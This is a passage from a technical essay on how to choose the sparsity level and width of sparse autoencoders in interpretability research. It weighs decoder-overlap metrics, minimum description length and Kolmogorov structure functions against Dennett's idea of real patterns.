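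Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the SAEs' L0 from 15 to 45 and measured how well each latent detected the feature closest to it. Precision is the share of a latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines the two and has a maximum of 1. Raising L0 improved recall and lowered precision. The best SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Simple linear classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information needed to detect those features more accurately was available.

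No L0 made the SAEs correct in this model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call an L0 of 25 a good setting for most of the SAEs. That is below the true L0, as one would expect for narrow SAEs. But choosing an L0 here means trading precision against recall, which looks more like Dennett's choice between kinds of error than like the sharp success at an L0 of 11. A researcher who wants to catch every appearance of a feature has reason to choose a higher L0 than one who wants few false alarms.

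Reconstruction quality was again a poor guide to how well an SAE recovered the features. Matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but recovered the features badly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better and recovered the features even worse.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows a similar conflict on the other side of the true L0. Its artificial network represents 32 features in 8 dimensions. If its sparsity setting of 0.95 has the usual meaning, that each feature is absent 95% of the time, then about 1.6 features are present at a time and every SAE in the comparison had too high an L0.

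| Average L0 (L1 penalty) | Reconstruction error | Share of features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |

The shares refer to the 22 features that the network represented well. As L0 fell towards the true value, the SAEs found five times as many of these features, but the SAEs' error rose more than fourfold. Choosing the SAE with the lowest error would therefore have meant choosing the one with the worst dictionary. Each setting had only three seeds, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the direction is clear.

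The best sparsity setting in a sweep can still recover the features poorly. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, used an L1 penalty to train 200 SAEs on activations made from 256 features in 64 dimensions. When half of the features were in parent–child pairs, the learned directions came closest to the true ones at a middle value of the penalty, 0.003. At that value, a typical feature's best match had a cosine similarity of only 0.73, and about 23 of the 256 features had a match above 0.9. None of the 200 SAEs recovered the dictionary, although all of them reconstructed the activations almost perfectly. Training for twice as long at the best penalty changed almost nothing.

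None of Plascencia's SAEs came near the true L0, so the result doesn't show that SAEs fail there. At the best penalty, about 115 latents were active at a time, counting even very weak ones, while only about 6 features were present. A sweep over λ may miss the L0 values that matter, and a peak in the middle of the sweep doesn't mean the SAE at the peak is correct.

### Looking for the true L0 of a language model

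In a language model nobody can compare latents with the true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents each contain some of the same feature, their directions will overlap. They measure this overlap by the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

c_dec = (2 / h(h − 1)) Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|, summed over all pairs i < j,

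where h is the width and dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. Suppose two latents track perpendicular features, but each also has a similarity of 0.3 with a third feature. Their similarity with each other is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of zero.

In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest around there when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features in 40 dimensions, which forced them to overlap. For the SAEs with 25 latents, it was lowest near an L0 of 7.6.

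They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b, with three seeds at each L0. In both models, c_dec rose steeply at low L0, with the bend in the curve at an L0 of about 200. As a check, they tested classifiers that used only a few latents on more than 100 labelling tasks. The classifiers did best near the same L0. Most of the open-source SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, as do many newer ones, including Qwen-Scope's at 50.

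The upper end is much less clear. Llama's curve has a definite minimum, but Gemma's is shallow over a long stretch that includes its lowest point. On layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that c_dec is better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly wrong, especially one that is too low, than at finding an exact optimum. The evidence supports this weaker claim rather than the forum post's claim that only one L0 is valid.

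Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that one L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. They measured how strongly the activations on layer 12 project onto each latent's direction. Almost all activations should project moderately onto a mixed latent, so the projections should spread widely around zero. The spread was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and much narrower at 200. It was narrower still at 750, but a second group of very large projections appeared. They suspect that some latents had become cleaner and others more mixed. BatchTopK ends up with one threshold for all latents, which may not suit every latent. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, which may be why it did much better at a high L0. If there is a correct sparsity, it is probably a firing rate for each latent, and an SAE could have the correct L0 with most of the individual rates wrong.

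The measure relies on the true features being close to perpendicular. The directions of individual neurons are exactly perpendicular, so they would score zero even though most neurons are polysemantic. A low c_dec is therefore evidence of clean latents only among SAEs of the same kind and width, and only if related features such as "dog" and "wolf" don't point in similar directions in the network. Its agreement with the classifiers is somewhat reassuring, but Mencattini and colleagues audited common metrics and found that this kind of test tracks their theory only weakly.

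### Does a language model have a true L0?

All of these artificial models start from a list of features that someone wrote, so the average number of features present has a definite value. The argument applies to a language model only if the model also has such a list, and Smith's case against the strong feature hypothesis is an argument against assuming that it does.

Smith accepts that researchers have found many clear examples of features, but these don't show that everything a network represents is a direction with a single meaning. Finding more examples wouldn't necessarily show this either.

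His doubts about simple meanings directly affect the true L0. He asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler. A text that mentions a greyhound has three features present if the list contains "animal", "dog" and "greyhound", but only one if the list contains only breeds. Unless something in the network determines which list is right, the text has no definite number of features, and there is no definite average across texts.

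*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs activations can separate them without further assumptions. An SAE that represents them with one latent will have the same error as an SAE that uses two, and a lower L0. They might still function as two features in the network, for instance if later layers use each for a different purpose, but a researcher would have to look at those layers to find out.

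Smith also points out that a direction may have a definite role without a meaning people can recognise. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a count, which describes neither the program's input nor its output. This is a problem for judging latents by the texts that activate them, but not for the idea of a true L0, since a counter is still one variable and we can count it. A network's tacit knowledge is a more serious problem. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible continuations, and the reason for its choice may exist only in the search as a whole. Smith suspects that features are sometimes just a by-product of such processes. The true features would then describe the network only partly, and an SAE that has to reconstruct whole activations would also have to fit whatever else is in them.

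A thought experiment from a forum discussion of SAEs shows how a dictionary could match the data but not the variables a network uses. In it, a network draws animals, and its later layers use the same fifty variables, such as size, furriness and tail length, for every drawing. A wide SAE trained on those layers might find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", with one active at a time. An L0 of 1 would fit the animals that people ask for, but the network's own variables would give an L0 of 50. Someone replied in the same discussion that a language model does a huge number of different things but only a few at once, so most variables are inactive on most inputs even if each task uses its variables densely. That makes sparsity plausible in language models, but the number of active variables would then depend on the task and could be large for some texts.

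The bend in the curves is the best reply to these doubts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a pattern in artificial models that have a list of features, then found a similar one in two language models, where the results of an independent test peaked in the same place. If language models had nothing like a definite set of features, this agreement would be a coincidence. The agreement should make us more confident that SAEs with an L0 of 10 or 20 combine things that are separate in the network.

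But a low L0 could make latents overlap even if the network has no fixed set of features. If the activations vary a great deal along a few common directions, an SAE that may use only ten latents per token has to rebuild those directions, and it can do so by adding a share of them to many latents. With a larger budget, it can give them latents of their own, and c_dec falls. A useful control would repeat the sweep on random vectors with the same variances and correlations as Gemma's activations. If the same bend appeared, it would be evidence about the shape of the activations, not about features. The peak in the labelling tasks is harder to explain this way, but people chose the labels, so it may reflect which L0 suits human concepts.

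### Knowing how the frames were made

The artificial models are like Dennett's frames A to F, which also came from a known rule. The 50-feature model has a correct L0, just as frame A has a correct noise ratio. Under the strong feature hypothesis, a network's activations also come from a definite process and have a correct L0. Fodor similarly demands a definite process behind the noise in a person's behaviour.

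Dennett's reply to Fodor, the second set of frames, applies here too. In those frames, bars emerged from scattered dots. If someone fitted striped patterns of various widths to them, bars about ten dots wide would fit best. That would be a real fact about the frames, and it would recur every time the process ran, but it wouldn't mean that the process contained a bar width. An L0 of about 200 could be the best fit for Gemma in the same way. The vague upper end of Gemma's curve resembles bars whose edges fall at column 9 or 11, although ordinary noise could also produce it in a network that does have a fixed set of features.

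Dennett also thought that knowing how a frame was made doesn't settle how to describe it, and we know how the 50-feature model's activations were made. The SAE with an L0 of 5 has the wrong features, but its error is little more than half that of the true features at the same L0, so its dictionary gives the better short description of the activations. By Dennett's standard of compression, the SAE has found a real pattern if that description, including the dictionary itself, is shorter than the raw activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are still right that the SAE is wrong about which features produced the data, because a dictionary can compress activations well without identifying those features. A researcher who wants to know what the network computes needs to identify them.

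## Can the shortest description choose the sparsity level once the error is fixed?

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes using compression to choose among SAEs when researchers can't check them against a network's true features. A researcher first decides how much error to accept, then picks the SAE within that limit that describes the activations in the fewest bits. This applies the minimum description length (MDL) principle, a rule from statistics that prefers whichever model allows the shortest description of the data.

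### The sender, the receiver and the decoder

Suppose a sender wants to give a friend a network's activations, and the friend will accept errors up to a tolerance, ε. The sender transmits the active latents and their strengths for every token, and also the decoder, which turns them back into approximate activations. Statisticians call this a two-part code:

description length = bits for the latents on all tokens + bits for the decoder.

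Only the first part grows with the amount of text, so the decoder hardly matters once there is enough text. For example, a decoder with 25,000 directions in 768 dimensions takes about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number. That adds about 154 bits per token over a million tokens, but only about 0.15 bits per token over a billion.

For the latents, Ayonrinde and colleagues give an upper limit:

bits per token ≲ L0 · (B + log₂ D).

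Here D is the width and B is the number of bits for each strength. The sender needs log₂ D bits to identify each active latent, so the description length grows with width as well as with L0. With an L0 of 65, a width of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, doubling the width adds one bit for every active latent, or 65 bits per token. The wider SAE then has the shorter description only if it reaches the same error with 62 or fewer active latents.

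The definition of the best SAE follows from this:

MDL_ε(x) = the minimum of DL(SAE) over all SAEs with Loss(x, x̂) < ε,

where DL is the description length. An SAE that reaches the minimum is "ε-MDL-optimal". To find one, a researcher would take five steps:

1. Choose the tolerance ε. It can limit the reconstruction error, or the loss in the language model's predictions when reconstructions replace the activations.
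2. Train a set of SAEs that stay within the tolerance.
3. Round the strengths more and more coarsely until the loss exceeds the tolerance, to find how many bits each strength needs.
4. Compute each SAE's description length from how often each latent takes each rounded strength, by summing −p log₂ p over all latents and strengths.
5. Select the SAE with the shortest description.

Without some restriction on the decoder, the shortest description would be useless. If the activations come from the language model GPT-2, the friend could use GPT-2 as the decoder. The sender would transmit only the text, at no more than 15.6 bits per token, and the friend would compute every activation exactly but learn nothing about how GPT-2 works. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes the same point with a zip file, which is shorter than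 the original but not obviously easier to understand.

Ayonrinde and colleagues rule such decoders out by requiring "independent additivity", which means that the explanation of several latents together must be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. An SAE with 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs, so nobody could understand it if every pair needed its own explanation. An ordinary SAE meets the requirement because its decoder just adds directions.

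### Three descriptions of GPT-2

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the formula with an open-source SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They compare it with sending the 768 numbers of each activation directly, and with a dictionary that has a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so that dictionary would need 50,257¹²⁸ latents, with one active at a time.

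| Code | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 · (7 + log₂ 25,000) | 1,405 |
| Raw activation | 768 · 7 | 5,376 |
| One latent per text | 1 · (7 + 128 · log₂ 50,257) | 2,006 |

The published figure for the last row, 13,993, is the product of the 7 bits for the strength and the 1,999 bits for the latent, but the formula adds them, which gives 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest description of the three, but the extreme dictionary's is only about 1.4 times as long, not ten times. That dictionary fails for a simpler reason: no sender could transmit its decoder.

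A bigger problem is that the three codes don't have the same error. The SAE explains 93% of the variance, while Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the other two codes as lossless. They admit that this makes the comparison slightly unfair, but it accounts for most of the gap between 5,376 and 1,405 bits. By Shannon's theory, if the receiver accepts an error of 7% of the variance, 768 numbers can always be sent in 768 · ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1,473 bits. The SAE's figure is also too high, because the formula counts bits for the order in which the sender lists the latents, which the receiver doesn't need to know. Without those bits, the SAE takes about 1,100. Both corrected numbers are upper limits, so either code could be shorter at equal error.

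### Strokes, fragments and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues carried out the full procedure on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on the images themselves, usually for more than a thousand passes through the data, and set the tolerance at a mean squared error of 0.0150. Rounding each active strength to about 5 bits changed the error by only about 0.0001. They then compared SAEs that had the same error but different widths and L0 values.

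The shortest description came from an SAE in the middle of the range. Its latents looked like pen strokes, long enough to recognise and general enough to appear in several digits. Narrower SAEs with a higher L0 had latents for small fragments of digits, and the narrowest had latents that looked like the diffuse patterns that principal component analysis finds. The descriptions from these narrower SAEs were longer because they had to include the strengths of so many active latents. Wider SAEs with a lower L0 had latents that resembled whole digits from the data set. These SAEs used few latents per image, but each one took more bits to identify in the larger dictionary.

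This MNIST result is the best evidence for the method. People write digits with strokes, so the shortest description matched something about how the data arose. A penalty on L0 alone would have favoured the memorised digits. Earlier, Bricken and others had found that the entropy of an SAE's latents changed direction at the correct number of features in artificial data. But MNIST is a small set of simple images, and Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the latents by eye at a single tolerance.

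### When splitting saves bits

Counting bits also gives a rule for when a feature should split. Suppose features A and B are each either present or absent. An SAE can have one latent for each and activate both when both are present, or it can split them into three latents that never fire together: "A without B", "B without A" and "A and B". The reconstruction is the same, but splitting always lowers L0, because an input with both features then needs one active latent instead of two. A penalty on L0 therefore favours splitting however rarely A and B occur together.

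Description length doesn't always favour it. If the sender reports each latent separately, a latent that fires with probability p takes H(p) bits. Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of inputs.

| Both present on | L0 unsplit | L0 split | Bits unsplit | Bits split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 9% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

When A and B are independent, adding the third latent makes the description slightly longer. When they nearly always occur together, "A and B" is the usual case and the other two latents almost never fire, so the split dictionary gives a much shorter description. The split dictionary starts to give the shorter description when both features are present on about 2.5% of inputs, a correlation of only about 0.16. So choosing the shortest description rules out splits between unrelated features but allows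 many others, including some that a researcher might not want.

The rule also depends on making the sender report each latent separately. At 9%, a sender who used the correlation could also transmit the two original latents in about 0.60 bits. An ideal code takes the same number of bits for either dictionary, because both distinguish the same four cases. Ayonrinde and colleagues code latents separately because they want people to be able to understand them separately. So this requirement decides between the two dictionaries, not compression alone.

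### Parents and children

Some features appear only when another does. Every bird is an animal, so a "bird" feature implies an "animal" feature. An SAE with a penalty on L0 will tend to learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which never fire together. If 10% of inputs contain an animal and 5% contain a bird, L0 is 0.10 and encoding the two latents takes 2 · H(0.05), or 0.573 bits.

The sender could instead report "animal" first, and mention "bird" only when there is an animal:

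H(0.10) + 0.10 · H(0.5) = 0.569 bits.

This is shorter because the sender sends no bits about birds when there are no animals. With separate latents, the sender has to report on both even when the first report rules out the second latent. The difference is tiny here but grows when the features are more common. If half of all inputs contain an animal and a quarter contain a bird, the description shrinks from 1.62 bits to 1.50.

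In the first example, L0 rises from 0.10 to 0.15 because an input with a bird now has two active latents. So a method that minimises L0 would never choose this arrangement, although "animal" is surely a more useful latent than "animal other than a bird". Absorption leaves similar gaps in the general latents of language model SAEs. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest building SAEs whose decoders are trees, in which a child latent can fire only if its parent does. They think this keeps independent additivity, because each tree can still have its own explanation.

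### Each tolerance has its own winner

The method selects a width and an L0 together, but only after someone has chosen ε. We can see the effect of ε in the earlier example with the concepts "dog", "barking" and "rain". Every concept there has a strength of 1, so the sender only has to report which latents are active.

| Latents | Average error | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| "dog and barking" | 0.44 | 0.80 |
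| "dog and barking", "rain" | 0.14 | 1.68 |
| "dog", "rain" | 0.26 | 1.82 |
| "dog and barking", "rain", "dog without barking" | 0.02 | 2.21 |
| the same three and "barking without dog" | 0 | 2.35 |
| "dog", "barking", "rain" | 0 | 2.65 |

Of these dictionaries, the first gives the shortest description at a tolerance of 0.5, the second at 0.2, the fourth at 0.05 and the fifth at 0.01. The dictionary with one latent for each concept never does, because dogs and barking occur together too often. The shortest description can therefore mix concepts at every tolerance, even when the error is zero. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that researchers can avoid the penalty for pure latents only by changing the training data. The example with birds suggests that they could instead change the code so that concepts that occur together take fewer bits to report.

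The four winners extend one another, so lowering ε only adds detail. This need not hold for trained SAEs, which learn a new dictionary each time. On MNIST, the shortest description at a much looser tolerance might use whole digits, since a few templates are enough for a rough likeness.

Jones and Brown's disagreement over the dots has the same structure. Fixing the tolerance would settle which man's rule is better, but the two men disagree about what the tolerance should be.

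Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that nobody can use MDL to pick an L0 for a given width, because the method requires all the SAEs to have nearly the same reconstruction error, and SAEs of the same width with different L0 values have different errors. The definition only requires the error to be below ε, so the method still returns an answer, but that answer is almost always the lowest L0 that meets the tolerance, since every additional active latent adds bits. Choosing ε at a fixed width therefore amounts to choosing L0, and the objection is right in substance. MDL helps choose L0 only when width and L0 vary together at the same error, as they did on MNIST. Varying both takes a lot of compute, and Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that future SAEs could include the description length in their training loss.

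In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial model with 50 features, whether the method would find the true L0 of 11 depends on the error tolerance. For an SAE with 50 latents and a tolerance close to zero, the method should choose 11, because an L0 of 5 leaves too much error and an L0 of 18 takes more bits. At a tolerance of 3, the SAE with an L0 of 5 qualifies with its error of 2.73, and it has a shorter description than the SAE with the true features. To get the right answer, a researcher would have to know that the correct dictionary leaves almost no error. Language model SAEs always leave a good deal of error, and nobody knows how much a correct dictionary would leave.

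### Taking the tolerance from a task

In *Structuring Sparsity*, the most thorough recent use of MDL, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) looked for an error tolerance that wasn't arbitrary. They rounded the activations of the vision model DINOv3 more and more coarsely and passed them to simple classifiers trained on the original activations. Accuracy in image classification and segmentation hardly fell until the rounding preserved less than about 80% of the variance. Depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. The measured tolerance therefore depends on the task, and a researcher studying how DINOv3 recognises objects could accept a larger error than one studying how it judges distance.

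Fel and colleagues then compared ordinary SAEs with dictionaries made of blocks, which are small groups of directions that switch on together. Blocks save bits because the sender identifies each active block rather than every direction in it. Identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192, with three directions in each, takes about 164 bits, while identifying 48 active latents out of 24,576 in an SAE takes about 497. But the sender has to transmit a strength for every direction in an active block, even those that contribute little. Across 288 trained dictionaries, blocks generally gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and for one design the best block size was two to four directions.

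The preference for blocks held at tolerances of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the variance, so some conclusions from MDL don't depend much on ε. The exact block size was less certain. For another design, the best size was between one and three, where one is an ordinary SAE. Fel and colleagues warn that the minima are shallow and that they tested only a few sizes, so they trust the direction of the effect more than any particular number. They used the method to choose a block size at each width and sparsity level, but not to choose the sparsity level itself. Their description length also includes the residual, which lets them compare dictionaries with different errors.

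Outside SAE research, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation*, derived the sparsity penalty from theory and interpreted the whole loss as a description length. They learned dictionaries of 128 directions from small patches of photographs, with one penalty on the strengths and another on the number of directions in use across the whole data set. The theory gave a weight of 1.31 for the first penalty, close to the 1.33 that a search over many values found to be best. The derived weight still depends on an assumption that the noise has a variance of 1 once the data have been rescaled. Like a tolerance, this assumption determines how much an error adds to the description length relative to a strength. They also had to choose the width of 128.

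*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion to their paper on explanation, says that MDL prevents unwanted splitting, gives a principled way to choose the width, and makes the explanation unique. The first two claims hold only for a particular tolerance and code. Neither shows whether the latents that MDL selects affect what the network does, or whether other latents could replace them without making the explanation worse.

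That second doubt counts against the claim of uniqueness. Two SAEs that differ only in their seeds have the same width and nearly the same L0 and error, so their description lengths should be nearly equal. Yet Paulo and Belrose found that such SAEs can differ in more than half of their latents. A description that is a few bits shorter is hardly a reason to believe one SAE's latents and reject the other's.

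## Does counting the bits needed for the error single out one trade-off?

MDL at a fixed tolerance leaves the tolerance open because the sender's message is incomplete. The sender can complete it by transmitting the residual too. The receiver then adds the residual to the SAE's reconstruction and recovers the activation itself, to the precision at which the network stores its numbers. Every SAE now leads to the same result, so we don't need a tolerance and can compare SAEs by the total length of the message:

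total length = bits for the dictionary + bits for the latents and strengths + bits for the residual.

As an SAE gets less sparse, its list of latents gets longer and its residual gets smaller, so the total number of bits needed for both should be lowest somewhere in between. Dennett's test for a real pattern already counts the error, because the sender has to list the exceptions before comparing the message's length with that of the bit map.

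### Setting the sparsity of image dictionaries

Ramírez and Sapiro (2010), in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, used this total to learn dictionaries for photographs. They cut the photographs into small patches and described each patch as a sum of a few directions, much as an SAE describes an activation. They wanted to use the code length to choose the number of directions and the sparsity, which other researchers chose by trial and error.

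Photographs suit a complete code because their pixels come in 256 levels of brightness, so the sender never needs to encode an error more finely than one level. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) describe such a code in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*. For a dictionary of p directions, the sender uses log₂ p bits to give the number active in a patch, γ, and log₂ (p choose γ) bits to identify them. Each active direction takes one more bit for its sign and several for its strength. The code for the error allows for both random camera noise and a systematic misfit between the patch and the dictionary. Each number in the dictionary takes about ½ log₂ n bits for n patches, because more data justify more precision.

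The algorithm starts each patch with no active directions, then repeatedly adds the one that shortens the message most until none shortens it, so the sparsity can vary between patches. It also starts with a large dictionary and removes the directions that make the average message longer. On a standard collection of photographs, it ended with 250 directions and 4.08 bits per pixel, about half the 8 bits of a raw pixel. When Ramírez and Sapiro trained with squared error instead, they got 245 directions and 4.12 bits per pixel.

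They call the method "completely parameter free", which is slightly too strong, because they fixed several constants in the codes, including how coarsely to round the strengths. They also say that MDL treats a probability model as a tool, not as a statement about the true nature of the data. So 250 is the dictionary size that gave the lowest total bit count they found with their code, which doesn't show that photographs are made of 250 kinds of thing.

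Fixing the relative weights of the terms in a training loss requires an actual code for what each term measures, and interpreting the loss as a code length isn't enough. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets the three terms of a newer loss as the lengths of the residual, the strengths and the dictionary, but the second term still has a weight, λ₁, that somebody has to set.

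### What one more latent has to save

The following calculation is an illustration and not a published result. Suppose an activation has 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 Small, and an SAE's residual looks like Gaussian noise with the same variance in every dimension. Halving the squared error then saves half a bit per dimension, or 384 bits. In general,

bits saved = (768 / 2) · log₂(old error / new error).

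With 25,000 latents and 7 bits per strength, one more active latent takes 21.6 bits. It saves more bits than it adds only if it reduces the remaining error by more than about 3.8%. The precision of the numbers does not affect this threshold, because it adds the same number of bits to the old residual and the new one.

Under this rule, a latent has to remove a fixed share of the remaining squared error, and nobody has to choose the share. An SAE trained with a fixed λ instead requires each latent to remove a fixed amount. The rule also stops an SAE from fitting noise. If the residual is random, the best of 25,000 random directions typically removes only about 2% of it, which is less than the share a latent has to remove.

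The GPT-2 SAE that Ayonrinde and colleagues used leaves 7% of the variance unexplained. By this formula, it saves 1,473 bits per token, but encoding its 65 latents takes 1,405. The SAE therefore shortens the message by only 68 bits per token, and it would take more than two million tokens to save as many bits as are needed to send the dictionary.

The result depends heavily on the codes. The latents take about 1,103 bits if the sender leaves out their order, which the receiver doesn't need. The code for the residual matters even more. Suppose 100 directions carry 90% of the activations' variance, and the sender and receiver both know this. A sender without an SAE can then use short codes for the other 668 directions and needs 903 fewer bits per activation. If the SAE's residual is still spread evenly, the SAE saves only 570 bits.

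| Codes | Bits saved | Bits for the latents | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variances, latents listed in order | 1,473 | 1,405 | 68 |
| Equal variances, latents in any order | 1,473 | 1,103 | 370 |
| Unequal variances, latents listed in order | 570 | 1,405 | −835 |
| Unequal variances, latents in any order | 570 | 1,103 | −533 |

The exchange rate also changes. If the residual varies in only 100 dimensions, one more latent has to remove 26% of the remaining error, instead of 3.8%, to offset the bits it adds. So a researcher who minimises the total doesn't have to choose a tolerance, but does have to choose a code for the residual, and that choice can determine whether the SAE is worth using at all.

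The equal-variance code can be tried on published measurements from a real sweep. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) gives residuals for SAEs with 8,192 latents on several embedding models. For bge-base, whose vectors also have 768 numbers, the residual was 0.1875 at k = 32, 0.1619 at k = 64 and 0.1349 at k = 128. Going from 32 to 64 active latents adds 640 bits for the latents and saves 81 bits on the error if these figures are squared errors, or 163 if they are distances. The next doubling saves even less per added bit. Of the three settings, k = 32 therefore gives the shortest total code. This is far below the L0 of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for Gemma. The models are too different for this to be a contradiction, but it shows that a complete code can be shortest for a very sparse SAE.

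A shorter message can also come from a worse dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* reports that on Pythia-160M, at an L0 of 32, TopK explained 90% of the variance and matching pursuit explained 96%. Under the equal-variance code, the matching pursuit message is about 508 bits shorter per token. But the average similarity between matched latents from different seeds was only 0.51 for matching pursuit, compared with 0.78 for TopK. Matching pursuit had a similar weakness in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's large artificial model.

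### The simplest model with the shortest total

In 1974 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate structure from noise in a single string, without assuming any probabilities. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, worked out the theory. A model of a string x is a set S of strings that includes x. The sender first describes the set in K(S) bits, where K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. The sender then gives x's position in the set, which takes log₂|S| bits. Kolmogorov's structure function is the shortest possible second part when the first part may take at most α bits:

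h_x(α) = the minimum of log₂|S| over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

Dennett's frame B, with five bars and 90 wrong dots, makes a convenient example. Suppose the rule for the bars takes 40 bits.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frame of 900 dots | about 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Bars with 90 wrong dots | 40 | 418 | 458 |
| The same, listing the wrong dots in the top half | 251 | 207 | 458 |
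| This frame only | 458 | 0 | 458 |

No total can be much shorter than K(x). A model whose total reaches K(x) is called a sufficient statistic, and the simplest such model is the minimal sufficient statistic. If frame B has no description shorter than 458 bits, the last three models are all sufficient and "bars with 90 wrong dots" is minimal. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes the minimal sufficient statistic as dividing the information in x into structure and the randomness that remains. In frame B, the split is 40 bits of structure and 418 bits of noise.

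The three-way tie occurs because, once a model contains all the structure, adding noise to it only moves bits from the second part of the message to the first, so the total length stays the same. *Meaningful Information* describes the same effect for models that are programs instead of sets. The shortest total therefore doesn't single out a model, and we also need a rule to choose the simplest of the tied models.

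Vereshchagin and Vitányi also proved that at each level of complexity, the model with the shortest total is a best fit, meaning that x is as typical a member of the set as possible, with few simple properties to distinguish it from the other members. The result holds to within small logarithmic terms, and it doesn't require the process that produced the data to be among the models. This is useful for SAEs because the linear representation hypothesis may be false.

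### Jones, Brown and Ella again

For 9,000 dots, the message takes 8,274 bits with Jones's rule and 4,578 with Brown's. If no other rule helps and Brown's remaining errors are random, Brown's rule is the minimal sufficient statistic. Jones's rule is the best model that takes fewer than 2,000 bits, but it treats some of the structure as noise. This breaks the tie in Brown's favour, regardless of how fast either man can bet.

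Theorems of this kind hold only approximately, so someone still has to make a small choice about how close to the shortest total is close enough. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) discusses a version of the theory that makes this choice explicit by allowing an overhead of c bits. Jones's rule would qualify only if c were at least 3,696, so the choice hardly matters here. It would matter for an SAE whose total changed by only a few bits over a wide range of L0.

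Counting bits may not single out one interpretation of Ella. In the earlier example, each man was right on 80 of 100 predictions, so each needs about 72 bits to list his errors. If their interpretations are equally long, the totals are equal and the theory gives no way to rank them. But a sender could use both interpretations. When the men agree, they are right on 70 of 80 predictions, and those errors take about 43 bits to list. The 20 disagreements take one bit each, which brings the total to about 63 bits, nearly 9 fewer per 100 predictions than with one interpretation. If the second interpretation takes 500 bits to state, using both saves bits overall after about 5,700 predictions. The shortest message about Ella would then contain both patterns, which is a reason to call both real, though not the reason Dennett gave.

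There are also technical reasons to doubt that the minimal sufficient statistic is the meaningful part of the data. *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (2009) shows that such a model can contain some noise. Such a model also contains information about which short programs eventually stop, which is not what scientists usually mean by a pattern. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) listed as an open question whether two minimal models of a particularly well-behaved kind must carry essentially the same information when they describe the same string.

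### A cross, a mouse and a page of Wilde

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, but any compression program gives an upper limit on it. In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, de Rooij and Vitányi used such limits to test the theory on small images and a piece of text.

De Rooij and Vitányi took a black-and-white image of a cross, 64 by 64 pixels, and flipped 377 of the pixels at random. A search program then generated images that were both compressible and close to the noisy one. For each candidate, they added its compressed size, the bits needed to state how many pixels differed from the noisy image, and the bits needed to identify the noisy image among all images at that distance. The candidate with the shortest total had a compressed size of about 260 bits and differed from the original cross in only three pixels. A simple filter, which flipped any pixel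 that differed from at least five of its eight neighbours, left 40 wrong pixels. Choosing the shortest total gave the right separation of structure and noise without any prior information about the amount of noise.

Their other results were less clear. When they added Gaussian noise to a greyscale picture of a mouse, the image with the shortest total was too simple, since what it left out still had visible light and dark patches. Without the added noise, the only sufficient statistic was the picture itself.

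The last experiment used a passage from *The Picture of Dorian Gray* with 68 random errors, and gave the compressor the rest of the first two chapters as background. The version with the shortest total had 46 errors. It corrected 26 of the original errors but contained 4 new ones, and some other changes produced the wrong English word, such as "yearned professions" for "learned professions". The original passage took 3,344 bits with no background, 1,746 with the two chapters and 1,514 with the whole novel. What counts as structure therefore depends on what the sender and receiver already share, as Dennett found when he considered naming the frames A to F.

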